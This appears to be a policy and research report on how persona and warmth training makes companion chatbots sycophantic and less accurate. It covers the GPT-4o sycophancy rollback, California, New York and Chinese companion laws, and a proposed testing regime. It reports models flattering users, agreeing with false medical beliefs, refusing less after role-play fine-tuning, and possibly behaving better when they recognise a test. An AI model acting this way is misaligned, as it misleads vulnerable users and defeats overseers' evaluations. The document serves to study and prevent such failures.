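| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Suppose the weight starts at 0.20 and two changes each add 0.15. The honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, but after both, the flattering reply scores higher and training starts to favor flattery. A company that tests its changes one at a time would approve both.

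OpenAI did test the combined model, in four ways:

- **Automated tests** covered math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** had the power to block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests of hallucination (inventing facts) and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.
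- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The company had good scores and happy users, but a few testers were uneasy. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". An A/B test that measures what people like is a poor way to detect flattery. People in the *Science* experiments preferred flattering replies to critical ones, so a more sycophantic model may well do better.

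By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A companion AI company with fewer users and engineers might have taken much longer to notice.

The episode is good evidence that an ordinary review can miss a serious side effect of persona training. The cause of the side effect is less certain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation preliminary. OpenAI also published no error rates for the two versions, so it is unclear whether the update made GPT-4o less accurate on factual questions, as warmth fine-tuning did in the Oxford experiment.

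### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is only a tester's judgment. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some models before release
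- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

The promise to let testers' judgment block a release is the most valuable of these, because testers can notice problems that nobody has written a test for. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check. OpenAI didn't say how many doubtful testers it would take to stop a launch, or how much additional sycophancy it would tolerate.

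The promises do not mention checking whether factual answers get worse when a user is upset. A sycophancy test might cover this, depending on its questions. A test containing only requests for opinions on users' business plans would miss a model that gives sad people wrong medical answers.

OpenAI's review also can't cover changes its customers make to a model afterward. The Oxford team made its warm version of GPT-4o with OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, starting from a model that had already passed OpenAI's review. If a companion company fine-tunes a reviewed model in the same way, nobody has reviewed the new version. The duty to test it has to fall on the company that offers the companion, and the new state laws mostly place it there.

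### California's first companion law

California's SB 243 was signed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. Its exemptions include bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help. A general assistant that some people use as a companion is probably covered, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how the company markets it.

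The company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It can't offer the companion without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows are minors, it must also give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

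From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This number will be hard to interpret. A model that answers sad remarks with crisis referrals, as Llama sometimes did in tests by Shi and colleagues, would produce many referrals while failing to answer its users' questions. A company with few referrals might have happy users or a detector that doesn't work.

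SB 243 does not require companies to test for accuracy or resistance to attack. A company could replace a careful persona with a sycophantic one without breaking the law, as long as its notices and crisis protocol still worked.

### Risk assessments under Adam's Law

In September 2026, California went further with SB 1119. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law.

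This law comes closest to requiring a test of persona training. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use its companion must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The assessment has to include:

- a summary of the results of any evaluation of each harm that the law covers
- a description of the methods, with citations to the public benchmarks and research the company consulted
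- a description of any tests that don't rely on public benchmarks, or a justification for having none
- a description of any child safety experts the company consulted on new methods.

The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it has found, and keep a record of them.

Requiring companies to justify relying only on public benchmarks makes sense, because a model's benchmark scores can hold steady while its behavior gets much worse. But companies still choose their own tests, and the law sets no pass mark.

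The text doesn't mention accuracy, so whether an accuracy test belongs in the assessment depends on the harms covered: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. A wrong answer about a medicine could cause physical harm, so a careful company would test for accuracy, but a less careful one could test only for suicide and sexual content and argue that the law doesn't cover ordinary factual mistakes.

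A bigger difficulty is deciding when persona training triggers the duty. A "substantial modification" is an update that materially changes a companion's functionality or performance. Warmth fine-tuning made Qwen-32b about 21 points less accurate with sad users, which looks like a material change in performance. But the model did slightly better on MMLU, so a company that ran only that test could honestly conclude nothing important had changed. A company may therefore have to test for side effects to learn whether the law requires it to assess them.

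The law also allows one assessment for a "comparable set" of companions. This is practical for a service with many thousands of characters, but it could hide large differences between them. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained both Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger into Llama, and an assessment of Queen Catherine would have revealed very little about Freddy Krueger.

### Flattery, memory and long sessions

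SB 1119 also regulates how a companion behaves with children. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop it from, among other things:

- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in the child
- claiming a special understanding of the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery
- trying to diagnose or treat an illness, unless it is a regulated medical device.

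A persona might otherwise be designed to do several of these things. The rule on flattery is narrower than a rule on sycophancy, because a model can agree that the Earth is flat without praising the user. The medical rule may prevent some dangerous advice, but it doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate. For example, a companion could wrongly tell a child that coughing prevents heart attacks without breaking the rule, because it wouldn't be diagnosing or treating anyone.

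By default, children will have a limit of one hour per session and two hours a day, and the companion won't remember earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, a company can turn memory on by default if it has effective guardrails against the "degradation" of its safety measures. The law lists limits on conversations with many turns as one option. Such limits are a sensible response to persona drift, but time limits are a crude way to control it, because in experiments by Lu and colleagues, a painful disclosure could move a model away from its assistant persona in the next reply.

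Under the legislation, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis line. Lecher describes a stricter rule, reporting that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable.

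### Who escapes the California duties

Adults get almost none of this protection. A company that keeps children out has to check users' ages and publish how it does so, but it doesn't have to assess the risks of its companion. If Character.AI's new owner keeps minors off the platform, this law would let it retrain every character without assessing the results. But a company that doesn't check ages must give every user the protections meant for children.

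Companions already on the market need an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years after that. A company also needs an audit before releasing a modified companion if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. The auditor examines the company's policies and how it tested its safety measures. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The winning bid for Character.AI's consumer platform was only a little over $32 million, so many specialist companion companies are probably well below that threshold. The exemption covers the small firms most likely to use cheap fine-tuning.

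The public will see little of the evidence. A company must publish a general safety policy and a high-level summary of any audit, but can keep the risk assessment private. The attorney general can request the full audit report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over violations of the rules on behavior, crisis response and default settings. Only public prosecutors can enforce the risk assessment requirement, which is the one duty that involves testing before release.

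The changeover between the two California laws also seems to leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors and sets no delayed date for doing so, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws. The replacement duties don't begin until 1 July. Unless another law covers the interval, companies will have fewer duties toward children for those six months than they have now.

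### New York's ban on sycophancy toward minors

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines these as systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. This probably excludes some general assistants that people have turned into companions, such as the customised Claude called Theodore.

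New York's requirements resemble those in SB 243. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that a chatbot must not have when it talks to a minor. One is generating outputs "that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Others include:

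- suggesting that it is a human or fictional character who is alive or has feelings
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- offering personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
- encouraging secrecy or isolation.

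Together, these rules ban most of what makes a chatbot a companion. They also apply to far more products than the 2025 law did, because the new definition includes any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation. Customer service and technical tools are exempt only if they can't discuss anything else, so ChatGPT and Claude are almost certainly covered.

The rules also protect some adults. A company can offer the banned features only to users whose age it has checked, and an adult's own statement is not enough. Adults who don't want to prove their age will therefore get the restricted version.

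The ban on sycophancy is the closest that either state comes to regulating the errors found in the Oxford experiment. A warm model that agrees with a teenager's false belief about an illness could break the law, whatever the company intended. But the law doesn't define sycophancy or require anyone to measure it. It also applies "at any point" in an interaction, which is a demanding standard. Even before warmth training, the models in the Oxford experiment got 23.5% of questions wrong when the user stated a false belief. Newer models probably do better, but every model probably still gives in to users sometimes.

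The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. If a court counted each sycophantic reply as a violation, a thousand replies could cost a company $25 million. Fines on that scale would give companies a strong reason to test for sycophancy, even though the law doesn't require testing. The strength of that incentive depends on how the attorney general interprets sycophancy and whether courts count violations by reply, user or feature. The attorney general can also issue regulations, which could be used to define sycophancy.

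The restriction on memory prevents a companion from exploiting what it knows about a child, but it may also keep the companion from responding carefully. If a child told a chatbot on Monday that they had an eating disorder, the chatbot couldn't use that information when the child asked for a diet plan on Tuesday.

### What the four state laws would catch

| Law | Main duties start | Users protected | Test of a changed persona | Highest civil penalty |
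|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All, with extra duties toward known minors | None | None set; users can sue |
| California SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 | Minors, and everyone if ages are unchecked | Risk assessment, with tests chosen by the company | $15,000 per child per intentional violation |
| New York, 2025 law | 5 November 2025 | All | None | $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 law | 1 January 2027 | Minors and users without an age check | None, but sycophancy is banned | $25,000 per violation |

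A companion might tell a user who feels better to ask their doctor before they stop taking their tablets. After the company trains it to be warmer, it might instead agree that the same user can stop. If the user is an adult who has proved their age, isn't suicidal and knows that the companion is an AI, none of the four laws requires the company to test for this change before releasing the new persona.

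If the user were 15, California's 2027 rules would probably have required a risk assessment, which might or might not have included such a question. New York's ban on sycophancy might apply afterward.

The laws treat security similarly. They forbid several kinds of harmful output, and a company can hardly comply without some testing of whether its model refuses harmful requests. But they don't require the company to test disguised requests or to compare the model's refusals before and after persona training. The experiments with role-play characters showed that a model can refuse nearly all plain requests and still fail to refuse most disguised ones.

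Reminding users that a companion isn't human corrects mistakes about what they are talking to, but not about whether its answers are right. Many people who know they are using a computer program still expect it to be accurate.

### China's measures on humanlike AI

China's rules apply to adults as well as children. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character traits, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China, according to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

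Under this definition, a service qualifies because of the humanlike character it presents and the emotional relationship it offers. A general assistant with a slightly warmer tone might fall outside the definition, even if its tone has the same effect on accuracy as a companion's persona.

Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the measures set standards and limits for how models behave, and that companies are liable if they don't comply. Limits on behavior are a more promising basis for testing personas than notices or age checks, but their value depends on what companies have to measure.

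Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), think the rules should require more testing in advance. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of humanlike AI interaction services and how to achieve it") proposes a risk assessment that would come before the other controls, and a legal distinction between direct and indirect providers. That distinction could matter for persona training, where one company often builds the model and another gives it a character. If a persona makes the model less accurate, the company that built the model may know more about its weaknesses, but only the company that added the persona can test the finished companion.

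The scholars also say the rules use too few criteria to identify vulnerable people, and suggest adding a person's mental state. The Oxford results offer some support for this, since sadness made the accuracy gap much wider in three of the five models. But a company would have to infer users' mental states from intimate conversations, which creates a serious privacy problem.

### Cases under consumer protection law

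Companion chatbots also come under broader rules. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into them, and the EU's AI Act and Australia's online safety codes cover some of them. In the United States, general consumer protection law may matter more for adults than the companion laws do, because it applies to users of any age.

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. The claim about adults matters most here because, if courts accept that a chatbot's conduct can deceive users in the legal sense, a company whose companion confidently agrees with their mistakes could be liable even without a law that mentions sycophancy. The states would still have to prove their allegations, and a lawsuit comes after the harm. The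 case might persuade other companies to test their personas before release, but they would have to work out for themselves which tests to run.

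## What a review of persona training should test

Researchers have published tests for most of the possible side effects of persona training, but nobody appears to have combined them into a single review. A developer could do so by taking the steps below in order. For most of the tests, there is little evidence that a good score means users will be safe.

### Stating what the persona is for

The developer should first write down what the persona is meant to change, who will use it, and how large a loss of accuracy or safety would stop the release. Setting this limit in advance makes it harder to relax if the results are disappointing.

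*INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion behavior, provides categories for describing the persona. It classifies replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or doing neither. Sycophancy and humanlike self-description both count as reinforcing companionship, so a developer who wants an affectionate companion that still disagrees with people has to specify affection and agreement separately.

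Describing the users is harder, because their mental state is private. Deng and colleagues suggest letting new users choose from a list of reasons for using the service, which avoids building psychological profiles of them. The list is part of a three-layer proposal that covers testing the model, protecting vulnerable people at sign-up, and watching for risk during use.

One proposal divides testing between the company that builds the model and the companion platform. The model's builder now tests only a few fixed roles, such as a helpful assistant. It should test a wide range of personas and disclose the failures. The platform should test the prompts, memory settings and other features it uses. If it also fine-tunes the model, it should compare the fine-tuned version with the original.

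### Comparing the persona with the original model

Next, the developer asks the original model and the persona-trained one the same questions under the same settings, and counts the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

A tone-neutral or cold control can help show why accuracy fell, but the developer doesn't need one to decide whether to release the model. A wrong answer does the same harm whether the warm tone or the training conversations caused it. A company with little money could therefore train controls only after finding a drop in accuracy, to learn what to fix.

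### Sad users and mistaken users

The developer should ask each factual question in four ways: plainly, with a sad remark, with a false belief, and with both. The model should answer in its own words. In the Oxford experiment, plain questions and multiple-choice tests each missed much of the damage to some models.

A review should pay particular attention to supportive replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Character.AI with nine simulated users and judged 35.7% of its replies harmful. Harm was most common when the character supported and mirrored a user who held a harmful belief or intended to do something risky.

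A reply can also be accurate and kind but useless. The "deletion test" that Ariel and Laban used can catch such replies by ignoring the comforting sentences. Raters who had not designed the test agreed well with those who had, but AI judges agreed with people less well, so a developer should have people score at least a sample. The test is also meant to check whether an update has made a model worse.

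In longer tests, developers usually have another model play the user. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared simulated users with people in real ChatGPT conversations. People pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged their views and 8.2% of replies that endorsed them. Simulated users run on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. They reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the belief they were supposed to hold. A sycophancy test with such a user would put little pressure on a companion that tells an unwelcome truth.

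Developers who test with simulated users need to check each simulator against real conversations, because choosing a more capable model is not enough. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. Two Claude models came closer to the human pattern, although they pushed back much more often than people do. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did, so their approval is weak evidence that real users would be satisfied.

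### Whether test scores predict harm

The best evidence on this question comes from medicine, and it is discouraging. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

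When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, less often than the control group did. Some people left out important symptoms, and others ignored correct suggestions. In an extreme case, two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and only one was told to seek emergency care.

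In the Oxford experiment, the models' scores on MedQA, one of the question sets, were largely unrelated to how well people did when they used the models. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted real people's results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that, on other kinds of task, tests with simulated users overstated AI agents' success on moderately hard tasks and understated it on the hardest, so a developer can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

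A rise in MedQA errors after persona training is a warning sign, but reviewers can't use it to calculate how many people would be harmed. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release in healthcare. A companion AI developer could adapt their design by randomly assigning volunteers to the original model or the persona-trained one, giving them invented medical problems, and comparing the two groups' decisions. This test could show whether the persona made people's choices worse even if neither model was good at medicine.

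### Refusals and crises

The developer should send both versions plain harmful requests and disguised ones. This step is needed even with lighter training such as LoRA. When Zhao and colleagues used LoRA for role-play fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate for plain harmful requests fell from 95.1% to 83.3%.

Companions also need a test of how they respond to suicidal users, and clinicians have helped build two. The mental health company Spring Health developed one of them, VERA-MH, in which simulated users with different levels of suicide risk talk to a chatbot. The scoring covers whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it, directs the person to human help, stays supportive and respects its limits as an AI.

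*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked VERA-MH's scoring on 90 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and an AI judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The judge can therefore do much of the clinicians' scoring. However, the clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users were, and the study did not follow real patients. Bentley, Belli and colleagues warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification.

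The other test, MIRROR-Eval, evaluates finished products. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Liao, Lim and colleagues from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organization FAR.AI ran 960 simulated 20-turn conversations through public chat interfaces. The table shows how often an AI judge marked five or more instances of harmful behavior in one conversation.

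| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Neither a caring manner nor detecting the crisis reliably indicated safety. The companion apps often listened without judgment, but their crisis-referral rate was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. Grok detected the danger in 85% of its conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them.

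The exact percentages are uncertain because the six experts who reviewed the definitions of harmful behavior didn't review the judge's marks. The researchers also can't tell whether training, prompts or product design caused the failures, so a developer has good reason to run the same conversations on the original model.

### Long conversations

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions in 1,300 situations, with conversations of one, three, five or seven turns. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven. Only 16% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations had become unsafe by the first reply, so a test of single messages would have missed most of these failures.

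These rates come from a stress test and do not predict rates in ordinary use. The simulated user had instructions to press for a particular harmful behavior, and the researchers chose the simulator that produced the most failures. Average rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B.

Seven turns is also short for a conversation with a companion. The developer should run some conversations at least as long as its users' longer sessions and ask the same medical and personal questions early and late in each. It should then close the session and resume it with memory switched on, because if the persona prompt is missing when the session resumes, the result can look like drift.

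### A release decision

Suppose a developer has decided that persona training may raise the error rate by at most 2 percentage points. On 500 questions, the original model gets 60 wrong and the persona-trained model gets 80 wrong. The persona-trained model misses 40 questions that the original got right and answers 20 correctly that the original got wrong.

The rise is (40 − 20) / 500, or 4 points. Its standard error is about 1.5 points by the formula for paired questions given earlier, so the 95% interval is about 1 to 7 points. The model passes only if the whole interval is below 2 points. The true rise could be as small as 1 point, so the test doesn't prove that the persona breaks the limit. But it could also be as large as 7 points, so the developer has no good evidence that the persona is within the limit and should not release the model.

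Drug trials use the same rule when researchers must show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer could release a system whenever the test failed to prove harm, a smaller test would make release easier.

In this example, 500 questions were unlikely to be enough. Even if the persona had broken 30 answers and fixed 30, the interval would have run from −3 to 3, and the model would still have failed. The developer would need about 2,350 questions for a harmless persona to have an 80% chance of passing. A test of that size would also show that a persona that really adds 4 points exceeds the limit, because the whole interval, about 2.6 to 5.4, would be above it.

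The limit should apply separately to sad users and to medical questions, not only to the average. But each extra group gives a harmless persona another chance to fail by bad luck. With five independent groups and an 80% chance of passing each, it would pass all five only about a third of the time. The developer should therefore choose a few important groups and test each one thoroughly.

### Who should set the limit

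*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) follows safety engineering in analyzing risk by the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences. By that standard, one limit on errors can't suit every subject. A companion that gives the wrong year for a film does almost no harm, while one that gives the wrong dose of a medicine could kill someone.

A developer can reasonably set its own limit for casual conversation if it publishes the number before testing. It should not set the limit for medical answers, because it has too much to gain from a generous one. For those, clinicians should judge which errors are dangerous, and a regulator should turn their judgment into a common standard. Neither California nor New York has done this yet.

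Cutting the limit from 2 points to 0.5 multiplies the number of questions needed by 16, to almost 38,000 in the example above. Testing a more accurate model takes far fewer questions, because two versions that rarely make mistakes rarely disagree. If they disagreed on only 1% of questions, about 3,100 would be enough for the 0.5-point limit. A 2-point limit would be far too loose for a model that accurate, since it could let the error rate triple from 1% to 3%.

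### Monitoring and retesting

Tests before release can't cover everything users will say. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. Signs of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or trusting the companion's judgment over one's own, appeared in 63.2% of conversations, and visible harm appeared in 10.5%.

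Open models detected 12 of the 14 kinds of overreliance satisfactorily in at least one setup, so a company could monitor for them without sending private chats elsewhere. But an alarm for every sign would mostly produce false alarms, because at most one in six flagged conversations would contain visible harm, even if every harmful conversation also showed overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding gradually to patterns that recur and combine. Deng and colleagues suggest tracking when risky content starts and how long it lasts, and giving more weight to rare but serious subjects such as self-harm.

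This kind of monitoring won't catch a wrong medical answer that the companion gives in a calm conversation. The developer also needs to check a sample of factual replies, with users' consent or strong privacy protection.

Reviewers should repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt, memory or filters change. They should compare each new version with both the original model and the previous version. If they compared it only with the previous version, five updates that each added 1.5 points of error could all pass a 2-point limit and add 7.5 points in total.

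Outside auditors could check the developer's work. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reported on tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and others, done with experts from Stanford's medical school. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products. Neither these tests nor MIRROR-Eval needed the companies' cooperation. Such audits can find dangerous behavior, but they can't measure what persona training changed without access to the original model. An auditor would need the model from before and after persona training, along with the developer's written limits. The auditor would also need notice of updates, because companies change these products without publishing version numbers.

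### Objections to a mandatory review

Even small developers can probably afford the automated tests. Asking 2,400 questions in four ways of two models takes 19,200 replies, which an app with a few thousand daily users could easily generate in a day. VERA-MH is free to use, and Deng and colleagues point out that companies can reuse existing tools for automated safety testing. Trials with hundreds of people would be much harder to afford. A sensible rule might require these trials only of large companies and of products that offer health advice, or let small companies that use the same model share the cost.

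Platforms with user-made characters have a harder problem because they can't test every character. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) instead sampled 100 popular characters and 100 others on each of 16 platforms. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of difficult safety questions, compared with 17.7% for ordinary models. Safety varied with features such as a character's personality, occupation and relationship to the user. A program used these features to identify the less safe characters, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of a possible 1. This score combines the share of unsafe characters caught with the share of warnings that were correct.

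A platform could therefore sort characters into classes by such features, test a random sample from each, and test its most popular characters individually. If 59 randomly chosen characters from a class all pass, the platform can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the class would pass. In a class of 100,000, that could still leave 5,000 unsafe characters. The platform also has to base the classes on measured features, because a character's name can be misleading. In MIRROR-Eval, "Therapist" did slightly worse than "Bully Cheerleader". Karny and colleagues' method of forecasting a chatbot's traits from its prompt might help flag characters for testing, but they tried it only on a small model.

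Another objection is that a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would with a real user. Comparing two versions solves this only if both recognize the test equally often, and persona training could change that. Developers can make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real messages, running them through the ordinary app and keeping some of them secret. They should also compare the results with what monitoring finds after release. If a companion rarely agrees with false beliefs in testing but often does with users, the test has failed to predict its behavior. These measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

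Finally, users value warmth, and a review that counts only errors would push developers toward cold companions. A review should therefore also measure emotional support and limit how much of it a correction may remove. *CompanionBench* scores ten skills separately, including comforting people, tolerating uncertainty and challenging people at the right moment. Of the 28 models it tested, general assistants such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked highest, and three models specialized for role-play ranked near the bottom. One of the role-play models' largest weaknesses was in validating people's feelings, so they had not simply traded honesty for better comfort. However, *CompanionBench* has no human baseline, and it states that "a high score is no safety warrant".

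Training can also make kind replies more useful. Ariel and Laban tested versions of OLMo-2 on questions from distressed users with a practical problem. The share of replies that offered comfort in place of help was 52.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 13.8% after preference training. A reply can contain any amount of comfort and still pass their deletion test if it also contains the help the user asked for.
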